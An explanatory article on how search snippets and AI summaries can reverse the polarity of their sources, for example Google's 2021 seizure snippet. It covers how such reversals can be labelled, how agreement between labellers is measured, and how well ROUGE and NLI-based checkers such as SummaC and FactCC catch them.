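# Measuring whether extracted answers and summaries keep the polarity of their source

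## How an answer can say the opposite of its source

Search engines, chatbots and summarising programs answer questions by shortening existing text. They can get a date wrong or add a detail that isn't in the original. They can also reverse the original's meaning, so that a warning reads as a recommendation, or a fracture that a doctor ruled out is reported as a finding. Researchers usually count all these errors together, which makes it hard to know how often an answer means the opposite of its source.

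In a well-known case from October 2021, Google answered a query about what to do after a seizure with a featured snippet, a box showing a passage copied from a web page above the link to that page. The passage came from University of Utah Health and listed four actions: hold the person down, put something in their mouth, give mouth-to-mouth breathing, and offer food or water. Google's software had copied the list without the instruction above it, which told readers not to do any of these things.

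The US CDC's *First Aid for Seizures* also advises against all four actions and explains why. Restraint can injure the person having the seizure or the helper, and an object in the mouth can hurt the teeth or jaw. Rescue breaths are usually unnecessary because people start breathing again on their own, and food or water can choke someone who is not fully alert. In University of Utah Health's *How to Respond to Someone Having A Seizure* (2013), the emergency physician Troy Madsen also warned that an object could slip down the airway and block it.

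The page's layout caused much of the error. Linguists call the part of a text that a "not", "never" or "avoid" applies to the scope of the negation, and here a single negation at the top had a whole list in its scope. Every item on the CDC's list starts with "Don't", so a program that copies one item also copies the prohibition. In another of the university's pages, University of Utah Health's *How to Recognize the Signs of an Epileptic Seizure*, "Do not put anything in the person's mouth" is likewise a complete instruction, in the middle of a list of things to do.

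On its help page about featured snippets, Google says that automated systems choose them and that snippets on medical topics should not contradict expert consensus. The Utah page agreed with the consensus and only the extract broke this rule, so vetting pages for reliability would not have helped. Google also relies on users to report bad snippets. The public cases are therefore ones that somebody happened to notice, and we can't tell from them how many others there are.

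In August 2022 Google announced a check on whether several high-quality results agree about a fact, and a better detector for questions with a false premise, such as when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln. Google reported that it now showed 40% fewer snippets for false-premise questions, but that figure does not measure reversals. In *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, Robertson asked whether the changes solved every problem with snippets. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, acknowledged that neither would have helped with the seizure advice. He said the problem was whether the algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context".

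### What polarity is

Polarity is whether a text affirms or denies something, permits or forbids it, or reports a benefit or a harm. A reversal is an answer that a reader would understand as having the opposite polarity to its source.

The simplest opposites are a statement and its denial, such as "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". Rules can permit or forbid, and advice can recommend or warn. Claims about effects can say that the effect is good or bad ("the drops relieve the itching", "the drops make it worse"). In medical records, presence and absence matter a great deal, because doctors write down what they looked for and did not find, and "no fracture" is as much a result as "fracture". These forms can overlap, as in the seizure list, where each prohibition rests on a claim about harm.

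Comparing the number of "not"s in a source and an answer would miss real reversals and flag accurate paraphrases. "Avoid", "without", "unsafe", "a myth" and "too hot to touch" all carry a negative meaning, while "do not hesitate to call" is an encouragement.

The words "as a reader would take it" matter too, because readers interpret an answer in light of their question. Gizmodo found in August 2022 that a Google search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" brought up CDC advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC was describing how to use a tool such as tweezers. Google copied the sentence unchanged, but it looks like a yes under that question. Whether this is a full reversal depends on whether the CDC's page rules out using teeth or just doesn't mention it.

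### How polarity gets lost

The examples in this table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heading cut off | Keep out of the dishwasher: cast iron, crystal, wooden spoons. | For the dishwasher: cast iron, crystal, wooden spoons. |
| "Not" dropped | The museum is not open on Mondays. | The museum is open on Mondays. |
| Condition removed | Tenants may keep a dog if the landlord agrees in writing. | Tenants may keep a dog. |
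| Exception removed | Nobody may park here except residents. | Nobody may park here. |
| Pronoun tied to the wrong noun | The council closed the north bridge and opened the south bridge. It will stay open all winter. | The north bridge will stay open all winter. |
| "But" tied to the wrong half | The trains are running but not the buses. | The buses are running but not the trains. |
| Double negative misread | Do not fail to lock the gate. | Do not lock the gate. |

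A missing condition or exception is harder to judge than a missing "not", because it reverses the source for some readers and not for others. The shortened parking rule, for example, is right for visitors but wrong for residents. A similar omission may be behind a complaint about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes for the search page. According to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*, The Guardian found that the Overviews gave ranges for liver tests as if they applied to everyone, though they vary widely between groups of patients. A patient whose result falls inside the general range but outside the one for their group would see a result that suggests no disease when a doctor would suspect it.

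Sometimes the denial is in a different sentence from the claim it denies. In the 2013 broadcast, Madsen first repeats the popular belief that one has to put a wallet in the person's mouth, then talks about a spoon in a restaurant, and only then says "Don't do it!" A program that copied only the sentence about the wallet would repeat the seizure error, even without cutting a heading or dropping a "not" from the text it copied. Pages that correct myths contain many such passages, because a writer has to state a myth to reject it.

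A fix for the 2021 error can also reverse the meaning of an instruction. Attaching each heading to every item below it works for a list under "Do not". But the CDC lists its prohibitions under "What to avoid" and starts each one with "Don't", so the combined text would tell people to avoid not holding the person down.

### Copied answers, written answers and the source

An extractive answer is made of pieces copied from the source, and an abstractive answer is made of new sentences about it. Featured snippets are extractive. AI Overviews and most chatbot answers are abstractive, though they may contain copied phrases. Copying keeps the program from inventing words, and it prevents some of the errors in the table. For example, a program that copies whole sentences will never swap the trains and the buses. But copying doesn't prevent errors caused by a lost heading or a missing neighbouring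 sentence. A model that writes its own sentences can make both sorts of error.

However a program produces an answer, the answer can be faithful without being true. It is faithful if it contains only what its source says, even if the source is wrong, and true if it matches the facts. The Verge repeated a finding by The Guardian that Google had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the exact opposite of the right recommendation. If Google's model took this untrue advice from a page that recommends a low-fat diet, the answer was still faithful, and the fault lay in the choice of page. If the page recommended high-fat foods, the answer reversed the page's advice. The two faults need different remedies, and telling them apart requires checking the source.

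An answer's faithfulness also depends on which source it is compared with. University of Utah Health tells readers to call 911 if a seizure lasts more than two minutes, while the CDC sets the limit at five. An answer that advises calling only after five minutes is faithful to the CDC's advice but contradicts the university's.

Researchers in natural language processing classify the relation between a source and a statement as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A source entails a statement if it makes the statement true, contradicts it if it makes the statement false, and is neutral if it does neither. For example, the university's instruction "Do not put anything in the person's mouth" entails that one should not put a spoon there and contradicts the advice to put a wallet there. It is neutral on whether most seizures stop within five minutes, even though that is true.

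A reversal is one kind of contradiction. The five-minute answer contradicts the university's page without reversing it, because both tell people to call an ambulance and the error is in a number. An answer that adds a neutral detail, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, is unfaithful but doesn't reverse anything. Published error rates tend to mix all of these errors. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support in the cited sources, but this is not a rate of reversals. A test for entailment can also miss reversals. It can pass the seizure snippet, because every word of the snippet appears in the source.

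Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Ada ate bread" entails the more general "Ada ate food". With negation, the inference runs from the general word to the particular one, so "Ada ate no food" entails "Ada ate no bread" but not the reverse. Summaries often replace particular words with general ones to shorten a text. This is usually harmless in a positive sentence, but in a prohibition it forbids more than the source did. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet with water and not to drink grapefruit juice with it. A summary that reads "do not drink anything with the tablet" keeps the "not" but reverses the advice about water.

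### Why word overlap misses it

The traditional way to score a summary automatically is to count the words it shares with a reference, usually a summary that a person wrote. The standard family of such scores is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Each can give a precision (the share of the answer's words or pairs that also occur in the reference) and a recall (the share of the reference's words or pairs that also occur in the answer). Many papers report F1, which combines the two. If the answer has *a* items, the reference has *r*, and they share *m*, then

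F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*).

Deleting "not" reverses the advice in this invented 20-word reference: "Stay with the person, time the seizure, and remember that you should not put a spoon between their clenched teeth." The original and altered sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the feature under test. All 19 words of the altered version occur in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 19 / (19 + 20), or 0.97. For ROUGE-2, the reference has 19 pairs of adjacent words and the altered version has 18. They share 17, because the deletion creates one new pair, "should put", so the score is 2 × 17 / (18 + 19), or 0.92.

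By comparison, a sound paraphrase would be "Time the seizure, do not leave, and keep spoons and everything else out of the mouth." If only exact matches count, it shares six of its 16 words with the reference ("time", "the" twice, "seizure", "not" and "and") and two pairs of adjacent words.

| Answer | Meaning | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference without "not" | Reversed | 0.97 | 0.92 |
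| Paraphrase | Kept | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The dangerous answer scores much higher than the other, so anyone using these scores to choose between them would pick it. A better paraphrase would narrow the gap, but one that changes more than about one word could not close it, because the score treats "not" as one word among twenty, with the same weight as "a" or "their".

Length makes the problem worse. When the only difference from a reference of *n* words is one missing word, the ROUGE-1 score is 1 − 1/(2*n* − 1). At 20 words the loss is about 0.026. At 100 words, a normal length for a summary, it is 0.005, far less than the score would lose if the writer had replaced a few of the reference's words with synonyms.

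## Deciding what counts as a reversal and having people label it

Counting shared words can't detect reversals, so measuring them starts with people comparing answers with their sources and labeling the errors. Testers also need these labels later to judge automatic checkers. But most published labeling schemes were designed for errors in general, and few include a label for reversals.

### Labels that researchers already use

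The crudest scheme has two labels, faithful and unfaithful. In *Mycelium*, a comparison of test sets for detecting unfaithful answers, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that these labels don't distinguish a contradiction from an invented detail or a swapped name.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) introduced a finer scheme in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorting errors in news summaries by which part of the statement is wrong. A predicate error is a wrong action or relation, an entity error is a wrong person or thing, and a circumstance error is a wrong time, place, manner or modality (whether something may, must or did happen). A coreference error is a pronoun that refers to the wrong noun or to none, and a discourse link error gives the wrong order or cause. Two more types cover content that isn't in the article and sentences too ungrammatical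 to mean anything.

Their example of a predicate error is a reversal, in which the summary says that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that the article says it approved. But writing "reviewed" for "approved" would also be a predicate error without being a reversal, and other reversals fall under other types. Swapping the running trains with the cancelled buses is an entity error, and saying that the closed bridge will stay open after misreading an "it" is a coreference error. Adding up FRANK's types therefore doesn't give the number of reversals. Pagnoni and colleagues report that 60% of the summaries had at least one error, but that figure covers all the types together, in the output of models from 2021 or earlier.

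Other schemes sort statements by their relation to the source, which separates what the source contradicts from what it doesn't mention. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels "contradicting" and "fabricated". These correspond to contradiction and neutral, except that a sentence isn't fabricated if outside knowledge supports it. The paper also has a label for sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge, as when a golf article says that a player won a green jacket and the summary says he won the Masters. Another label covers sentences with two readings that would be labeled differently. About 15% of the paper's 2,044 summary sentences were unfaithful and 12% were fabricated, which leaves roughly 3% for contradictions of every kind.

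*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses five labels for claims: clear, vague, ambiguous (the cited pages conflict), incorrect (a cited page contradicts the claim) and omitted (no cited page addresses it). *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides unwanted errors into intrinsic ones, which the source contradicts, and extrinsic ones, which the source doesn't support. *RAGTruth* (2024) separates "conflict" with the source from "baseless" additions.

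These classes are a good place to look for reversals, but they also include other contradictions. Ding and colleagues' contradictions include a summary that credits the fighter Conor McGregor with his opponent's title defence, and *RAGTruth* counts misspelled names and wrong numbers as evident conflicts. One of Xu and colleagues' examples of an incorrect claim is a real reversal, though a harmless one. The AI Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the source said that it would not. A tester who adopts one of these schemes still has to pick the reversals out of the contradictions. Some reversals may also be missing, because a labeller, like an entailment test, can pass a copied snippet.

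The label closest to a reversal comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They compared the AI Overview and featured snippet that Google showed for the same search about pregnancy or baby care, and called the pair a "binary contradiction" if the two were direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe. They used a separate label for differing numbers and another for the remaining mismatches, including different preconditions and degrees of certainty. Binary contradictions made up 1.8% of the pairs, but this is not a rate of reversals, because they compared two answers with each other and not an answer with its source. If one answer says that feta is safe in pregnancy and the other says it isn't, each may be faithful to its own page. A tester can still use the definition to compare an answer with its source passage.

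*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives negation its own label. Doctors checked notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found 191 hallucinated sentences, meaning sentences the transcript didn't support, and 56 of these were negation errors.

| Scheme | Where a reversal goes | Does the label isolate reversals? |
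|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | Predicate, entity, circumstance or coreference error | No, it may go under any of several types |
| Xu and colleagues | Incorrect | No, wrong numbers and names go there too |
| Ding and colleagues | Contradicting | No, for the same reason |
| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted, intrinsic | No, for the same reason |
| *RAGTruth* | Evident or subtle conflict | No, shifts in severity go there too |
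| Hu and colleagues | Binary contradiction | Nearly, but for pairs of answers |
| Asgari and colleagues | Negation | Partly, as a reversal need not involve a negative word |

### A procedure for judging one answer

A tester who wants to count reversals can label each answer in four steps.

1. Find the passage that the answer came from. Keep its heading, the sentences on either side and any condition or exception, and note the question that the reader asked.
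2. Write down what a reader with that question would do or believe after reading the passage.
3. Write down the same for the answer alone. It's best if someone who hasn't seen the source does this, because a person who knows the right advice may read it into the answer.
4. Compare the two. If they are opposites, the answer is a reversal. If they are opposites only for a group that the source sets apart, it is a partial reversal, and the labeller records the group. Any other difference gets another label, such as wrong number, unsupported, overstated or incomplete.

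The first three cases below are invented, and the last comes from Hu and colleagues.

| Source | Answer | Reader of the source | Reader of the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drops are safe unless you are pregnant. | The drops are safe. | Uses them unless pregnant | Uses them | Partial reversal (pregnant readers) |
| The drops may relieve itching, but the only trial was small. | The drops relieve itching. | Might try them, with some doubt | Tries them and expects relief | Overstated |
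| Take the tablet with food. Do not drink alcohol with it. | Take the tablet with food. | Eats first and avoids alcohol | Eats first and learns nothing about alcohol | Incomplete |
| Pregnant women "should avoid all mould-ripened soft cheeses". | "all mould-ripened soft cheeses" | Avoids brie | Depends on the question | See below |

The lost condition becomes a full reversal if the reader asked whether the drops are safe in pregnancy. In a similar case, one answer said that pregnant women should generally avoid Alka-Seltzer, and the other said that they should avoid one of its ingredients unless a doctor prescribes it. Hu and colleagues classed this difference under "other mismatches", not "binary contradictions". A tester should therefore decide how to count partial reversals before the labelling starts, and report them separately. Otherwise two teams could get very different rates from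 the same answers.

Losing a hedge is an error, but it usually doesn't change the polarity. Ding and colleagues count a summary as unsupported if it repeats an anonymous source's statement without conveying that the statement is uncertain. According to Belikova and Rykov, TofuEval, a test set of dialogue summaries, has a label for opinion stated as fact. Both kinds of error leave the reader too sure of something that the source does lean towards. The exception is a hedge that itself expresses the polarity. If "is unlikely to help" becomes "may help", a reader who would not have bought the drops now buys them.

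Missing words can make an answer incomplete or reverse its meaning, so the labeller has to consider what a reader would do and whether they would be following the answer. Someone who reads only "take the tablet with food" might drink alcohol, but they wouldn't be following the answer. Someone who reads the seizure list without its heading would hold the person down because they were following the answer.

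The brie case is the hardest. Google highlighted the names of the cheeses and left out "should avoid", which Hu and colleagues recorded as a failure to highlight the most relevant part. The question was whether brie is *unsafe* in pregnancy, and a reader might correctly take a bare list of cheeses as a yes. If the question had been whether brie is *safe*, the same highlight would look like permission. Labellers therefore have to see the question, as with the tick advice.

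### Whole answers, highlights, sentences or claims

Labelling each answer as a whole is quick, but people miss errors. Under the usual rule, one unfaithful sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether labellers follow this rule. Five language models graded every sentence in four collections of summaries, and the researchers compared the human label for each summary with its lowest and average sentence grades. In two collections, the human labels followed the average more closely for all five models, and in the other two they did so for three of the five. The researchers then reviewed some of the summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences, depending on the collection, were unfaithful. These were errors of all kinds, but a single reversed instruction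 in a long and otherwise sound answer is the kind of error that a labeller who averages would let through.

Labelling by sentence helps annotators agree. Pagnoni and colleagues switched to it after getting lower agreement with a rating scale for full summaries. They still showed each sentence inside its summary, which matters for polarity because an annotator needs the previous sentence to know what "This" refers to in "This is dangerous".

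Bao and colleagues had annotators mark the exact words that were wrong, then gave each summary the worst label among its marks. This method works better for invented details than for reversals. When a program drops a "not", annotators can't mark the missing word, so one may mark the verb while another marks the whole sentence.

Claims are the finest unit, but using them requires splitting the answer first. Xu and colleagues had a language model do this and had two people check its work on 100 AI Overviews. Only 24 of its 1,379 claims were faulty, and none of those misstated the Overview. But the model missed 273 facts, about one in six, and a reversal in any of them would have gone unchecked. Splitting can also create an error, for example by turning "the drops are safe unless you are pregnant" into "the drops are safe."

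The highlighted part of an answer needs its own label, whatever unit the tester uses for the rest. Hu and colleagues judged highlights separately to represent people who scan a page and read only the highlights, and found more inconsistency between highlights than between whole answers.

Reversal rates for different units are not comparable. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and five of the answers contain one reversed claim each. The reversal rate is then 5% if the unit is the answer and 0.5% if it is the claim.

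### Who should do the labelling

Crowd workers can do this labelling if the tester trains and checks them. Pagnoni and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave them a tutorial, and admitted only those who scored above 85% on a test. They kept inserting sentences with artificial errors to check whether the workers were still paying attention. Three workers labelled each sentence, and on 201 items the majority label matched an expert's almost perfectly.

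Ding and colleagues used two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI and had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. Xu and colleagues also used two graduate students, one of them the first author. Even a trained person's label isn't reliable on its own. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), labellers with two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. I'd have at least two people label every answer independently.

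Annotators need subject knowledge when a text expresses polarity in technical language. A layperson may not know that an "unremarkable" scan is good news. Bao and colleagues removed samples containing European sports terminology after a trial run showed that their 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, didn't know enough of it. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to review clinical notes and had two of them check each sentence. Careful lay readers should be able to judge the polarity of first-aid advice in plain English, but not how dangerous a reversal would be.

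### Scoring severity separately

The label for an error's type should not also be used to measure its harm, because a reversal can be trivial, like the one about the Moon, and other kinds of error can kill, like a dose ten times too high.

Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations and omissions separately. Their doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). These figures cover errors of every kind, not just reversals, but the difference is a reason to label wrong answers and incomplete ones separately.

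Other scales mix severity with other factors. Bao and colleagues rank labels from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted, but "questionable" marks doubt about whether there is an error rather than how harmful the error would be. *RAGTruth* separates evident from subtle conflicts, partly by how easy they are to spot. A subtle reversal may well be more dangerous, since the reader is less likely to notice it.

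### Measuring agreement when reversals are rare

If two people label the same answers independently and often disagree, either the instructions or the cases are unclear. When nearly every answer is sound, the share of answers on which they agree can be high even if they never find the same reversal, because both label almost every answer "no reversal".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of answers on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. Then

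κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two labellers, Ann and Ben, read 1,000 answers and each flag 20 as reversals.

| | Ben: reversal | Ben: no reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: reversal | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ann: no reversal | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 5 + 965 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.97. By chance they would both say "reversal" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both say "no reversal" with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so *p*ₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. The raw agreement of 97% is misleading because they agree on only five of the 35 answers that at least one of them flagged. They would still agree on 96% of all answers if they had never flagged the same answer.

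Kappa also depends on how common reversals are in the sample. Suppose that two labellers each catch 90% of reversals and wrongly flag 2% of other answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is 0.78 if half the answers are reversals, but 0.42 if only 2% are. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94, measured on 100 claims with 20 from each of their five labels, although incorrect claims made up only 2.7% of the full data. Their result is good evidence that people can apply the labels, but kappa would probably be lower on claims drawn at random.

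Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers and with gaps in the data. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between labels for the same answer and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect between labels picked at random from the whole set. For Ann and Ben it also comes to about 0.23 or 0.24. A tester can give some disagreements more weight than others, e.g. by treating reversal against partial reversal as a smaller gap than reversal against faithful.

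### What agreement real studies reached

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two labellers judged whether each of 300 answers contained a hallucination. They agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.81. A third of the answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On those, they agreed on 86% and kappa fell to 0.69. None of the published figures here measures agreement on reversals alone.

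In FRANK, 91% of the workers agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual, but with three workers and two labels, that figure can't fall below two-thirds. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two labellers, was 0.58. It dropped to 0.39 for the type of error, even though Pagnoni and colleagues calculated this only for sentences that all three workers had called wrong. The workers found it easier to see that a sentence was wrong than to say what was wrong with it, so reversals extracted from a long list of error types may be unreliable.

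Bao and colleagues got an alpha of 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.68 when they counted benign errors as consistent, and to 0.58 when they also kept "questionable" as a third label. Their annotators worked alone before discussing their disagreements, and agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. Alpha calculated after a discussion doesn't measure how well two strangers with the same instructions would agree, so testers should calculate agreement from the first, independent labels.

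Hu and colleagues' three coders reached an alpha of 0.74 on 100 samples and discussed their differences before labelling the rest. A random hundred pairs would contain about two binary contradictions, so the alpha is very weak evidence of agreement on that label, which matters most here.

### Settling disputes

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* and FRANK used majority vote. Xu and colleagues resolved disagreements by adjudication, and Asgari and colleagues left them to a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep their labels after the discussion if they were confident in them.

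A majority vote is risky for reversals, because two labellers who overlooked a missing "not" can outvote the one who noticed it. It's safer to send every answer that anyone flagged to an adjudicator, who sees the source passage and the sentences from steps 2 and 3. This adds little work because there are so few reversals.

All the labellers can still miss the same reversal. Ding and colleagues ran five language models over most of their labelled sentences and rechecked each sentence where any model disagreed with the human label. This probably catches some oversights, but it lets the models influence the labels. One of the five was GPT-5, which the researchers then tested as a checker against those same labels, so its score may be inflated.

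## Scoring answers with an entailment model

Checking thousands of answers against their sources by hand is slow, so testers use a program. Many of these programs rely on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Researchers train NLI models on large collections of labelled sentence pairs. To check an answer, the tester supplies the source as the first text and the answer as the second.

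### From sentence pairs to a score

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that many later checkers copy. Its "zero-shot" version needs no training beyond the NLI model's own and has five steps.

1. Split the source and the answer into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and an answer sentence.
3. For each answer sentence, keep the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gives it.
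4. Average these maxima over the answer.
5. Flag the answer if the average is below a threshold.

If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails answer sentence *j*, and the answer has *N* sentences, then

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ.

The method takes a maximum because one supporting sentence is enough. In Laban and colleagues' example, the three sentences of a summary have maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The article doesn't support the sentence that scored 0.04. When they gave an NLI model the full article and summary at once, it missed this error and put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

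Splitting the texts into sentences helps because NLI training data consists mostly of single sentences. Laban and colleagues measured the benefit in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound summaries that a checker passes and the share of faulty ones that it flags. Random guessing would score 50%. With an NLI model trained on the standard MNLI dataset, the zero-shot method scored 56% on whole texts and 70% on sentence pairs.

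### A drug warning without its "not"

Suppose a program rewrites each sentence of a four-sentence leaflet but drops the "not" from the warning. The text and probabilities in this table are invented. Each cell gives the probability of entailment, followed by the probability of contradiction.

| Source | "Have one tablet every morning, with water." | "You should take ibuprofen with them." | "They can make you dizzy in the first week." | "Keep them below 25 °C." |
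|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet each morning with a glass of water. | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| You should not take ibuprofen with these tablets. | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| These tablets may make you dizzy during the first week. | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Store the tablets below 25 °C. | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.01 |
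| Highest in column | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.01 |

The SummaC score is (0.97 + 0.03 + 0.98 + 0.98) / 4, or 0.74. If the summary had kept the "not", the second maximum and the score would both be about 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore catch the error.

It would not catch the same error in a longer summary. If every accurate sentence scores 0.98 and the reversed one scores 0.03, an answer of *n* sentences scores 0.98 − 0.95/*n*. Ten sentences score about 0.89 and twenty about 0.93, and any answer with six or more passes. A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because NLI models tend to give loose paraphrases lower probabilities. Ten accurate but loosely worded sentences at 0.85 each would score 0.85, below the ten-sentence answer with the reversed warning.

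Replacing the average with the minimum would give 0.03 whatever the length. Laban and colleagues tried it, and balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because a single mistake by the NLI model can then fail an accurate summary. If the model wrongly fails 5% of accurate sentences, independently of each other, taking the minimum fails 40% of accurate ten-sentence answers. But the summaries in their tests usually had three sentences or fewer, so averaging hid a low score less than it would in a long chatbot answer. A tester looking for reversals should keep the sentence scores separate and review the low ones.

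### Using contradiction instead

The contradiction probabilities already in the table are a better signal for this error. The reversed sentence has a contradiction probability of 0.95, and no other sentence gets above 0.04. The highest value therefore stays at 0.95 however many correct sentences surround the reversed one.

It also separates reversals from other faults. The four versions of the summary below differ only in their treatment of the warning. The probabilities are again invented.

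| Second sentence | SummaC score | Highest contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "You should not take ibuprofen with them." | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| "You should take ibuprofen with them." | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| "You should take vitamin C with them." | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Left out | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The entailment score is the same for the reversed warning and the invented advice about vitamin C, since the leaflet supports neither. Only the contradiction column distinguishes them. Neither column shows that the last version omits the warning, because the method scores only what the answer contains.

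Contradiction scores can also produce false alarms. If a leaflet reads "Take two tablets. Children should take one," an NLI model may label the first sentence as contradicting the accurate answer "Children should take one tablet." A source of 50 sentences and an answer of ten make 500 pairs. If each pair has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a high contradiction score by mistake, 39% of accurate answers will contain at least one false alarm. Flagging an answer sentence only when some source sentence contradicts it and none entails it would remove alarms like the one about children. But it could also hide a reversal if the source repeats a myth before rejecting it, because the sentence with the myth may appear to entail the answer.

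Laban and colleagues compared the two signals in a trained version of their checker. With their best NLI model, balanced accuracy was 74.4% using entailment alone, 72.5% using contradiction alone, and 74.0% using both. With two other NLI models, the two signals did equally well alone, and combining them added 1.0 and 0.4 points. These figures cover all kinds of errors, which should favor entailment because the entailment score also falls when a summary invents something. The comparison therefore doesn't show which signal is better at detecting reversals.

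### Choosing a threshold

The tester must pick a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and published results can make this look easier than it is. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of their six test collections, using labelled examples from the same collection. Someone checking a new kind of answer usually has no such examples.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, ran several checkers with tuned thresholds and again with the threshold fixed at the middle of the scale. Without tuning, SummaC-Conv, the trained version of SummaC, fell from 71.3% to 62.1%. Their own checker, also called MiniCheck, lost only 0.4 points.

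A score of 0.5 also means different things for different checkers. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, scored expert-written summaries of science fiction stories with six checkers. With single sentences from the story as evidence, the average score was 0.10 from AlignScore and 0.67 from UniEval. A tester using AlignScore with a threshold of 0.5 would reject most of the experts' summaries.

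Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, record only which of two summaries each checker scores higher, rather than averaging the checkers' scores. They drop the pairs on which the checkers disagree. This is useful for training a summariser, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is sound. To judge that, a tester needs a threshold set on labelled answers of the same kind, including some real polarity reversals.

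### From FactCC to MiniCheck

Early attempts to check summaries with ready-made NLI models went badly. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that such models did barely better than chance, at about 52%. They trained their own checker, FactCC, and published it at a conference in 2020.

The researchers had no large set of labelled summaries to train the model on, so they generated one by rule. A program picked a sentence from a news article and treated it as a faithful claim, since it came from the article itself. The program then made unfaithful versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by changing the polarity. To change the polarity, it added "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb or removed a negation, so that "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted". The researchers also translated sentences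 into another language and back to produce paraphrases, which they used as faithful examples.

FactCC's training included reversals, but only those made with "not", never a change from "unsafe" to "safe". FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole article, and it scored 74% on 503 sentences from real summarisers. That score doesn't measure how well it finds reversals in practice. Before writing their rules, Kryściński and colleagues studied the errors of real summarisers and found that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common, while negation errors were less frequent.

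FactCC also did much worse on other people's data. When Laban and colleagues ran it on six collections, it scored 75.9% on the one its makers had labelled but averaged 62.8% across all six. The zero-shot SummaC method averaged 72.1%, mainly by splitting the texts and using a better NLI model. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%. It sorts all the entailment probabilities for each summary sentence into 50 bins, instead of keeping only the highest, and learns a weight for each bin. Laban and colleagues trained it on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

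AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) kept the maximum and the average but trained on 4.7 million examples from question answering, fact verification and summarisation as well as NLI. It also compares each answer sentence with passages of about 350 words. This should help with polarity, because a permission and its condition are often in separate sentences, and a passage can contain both.
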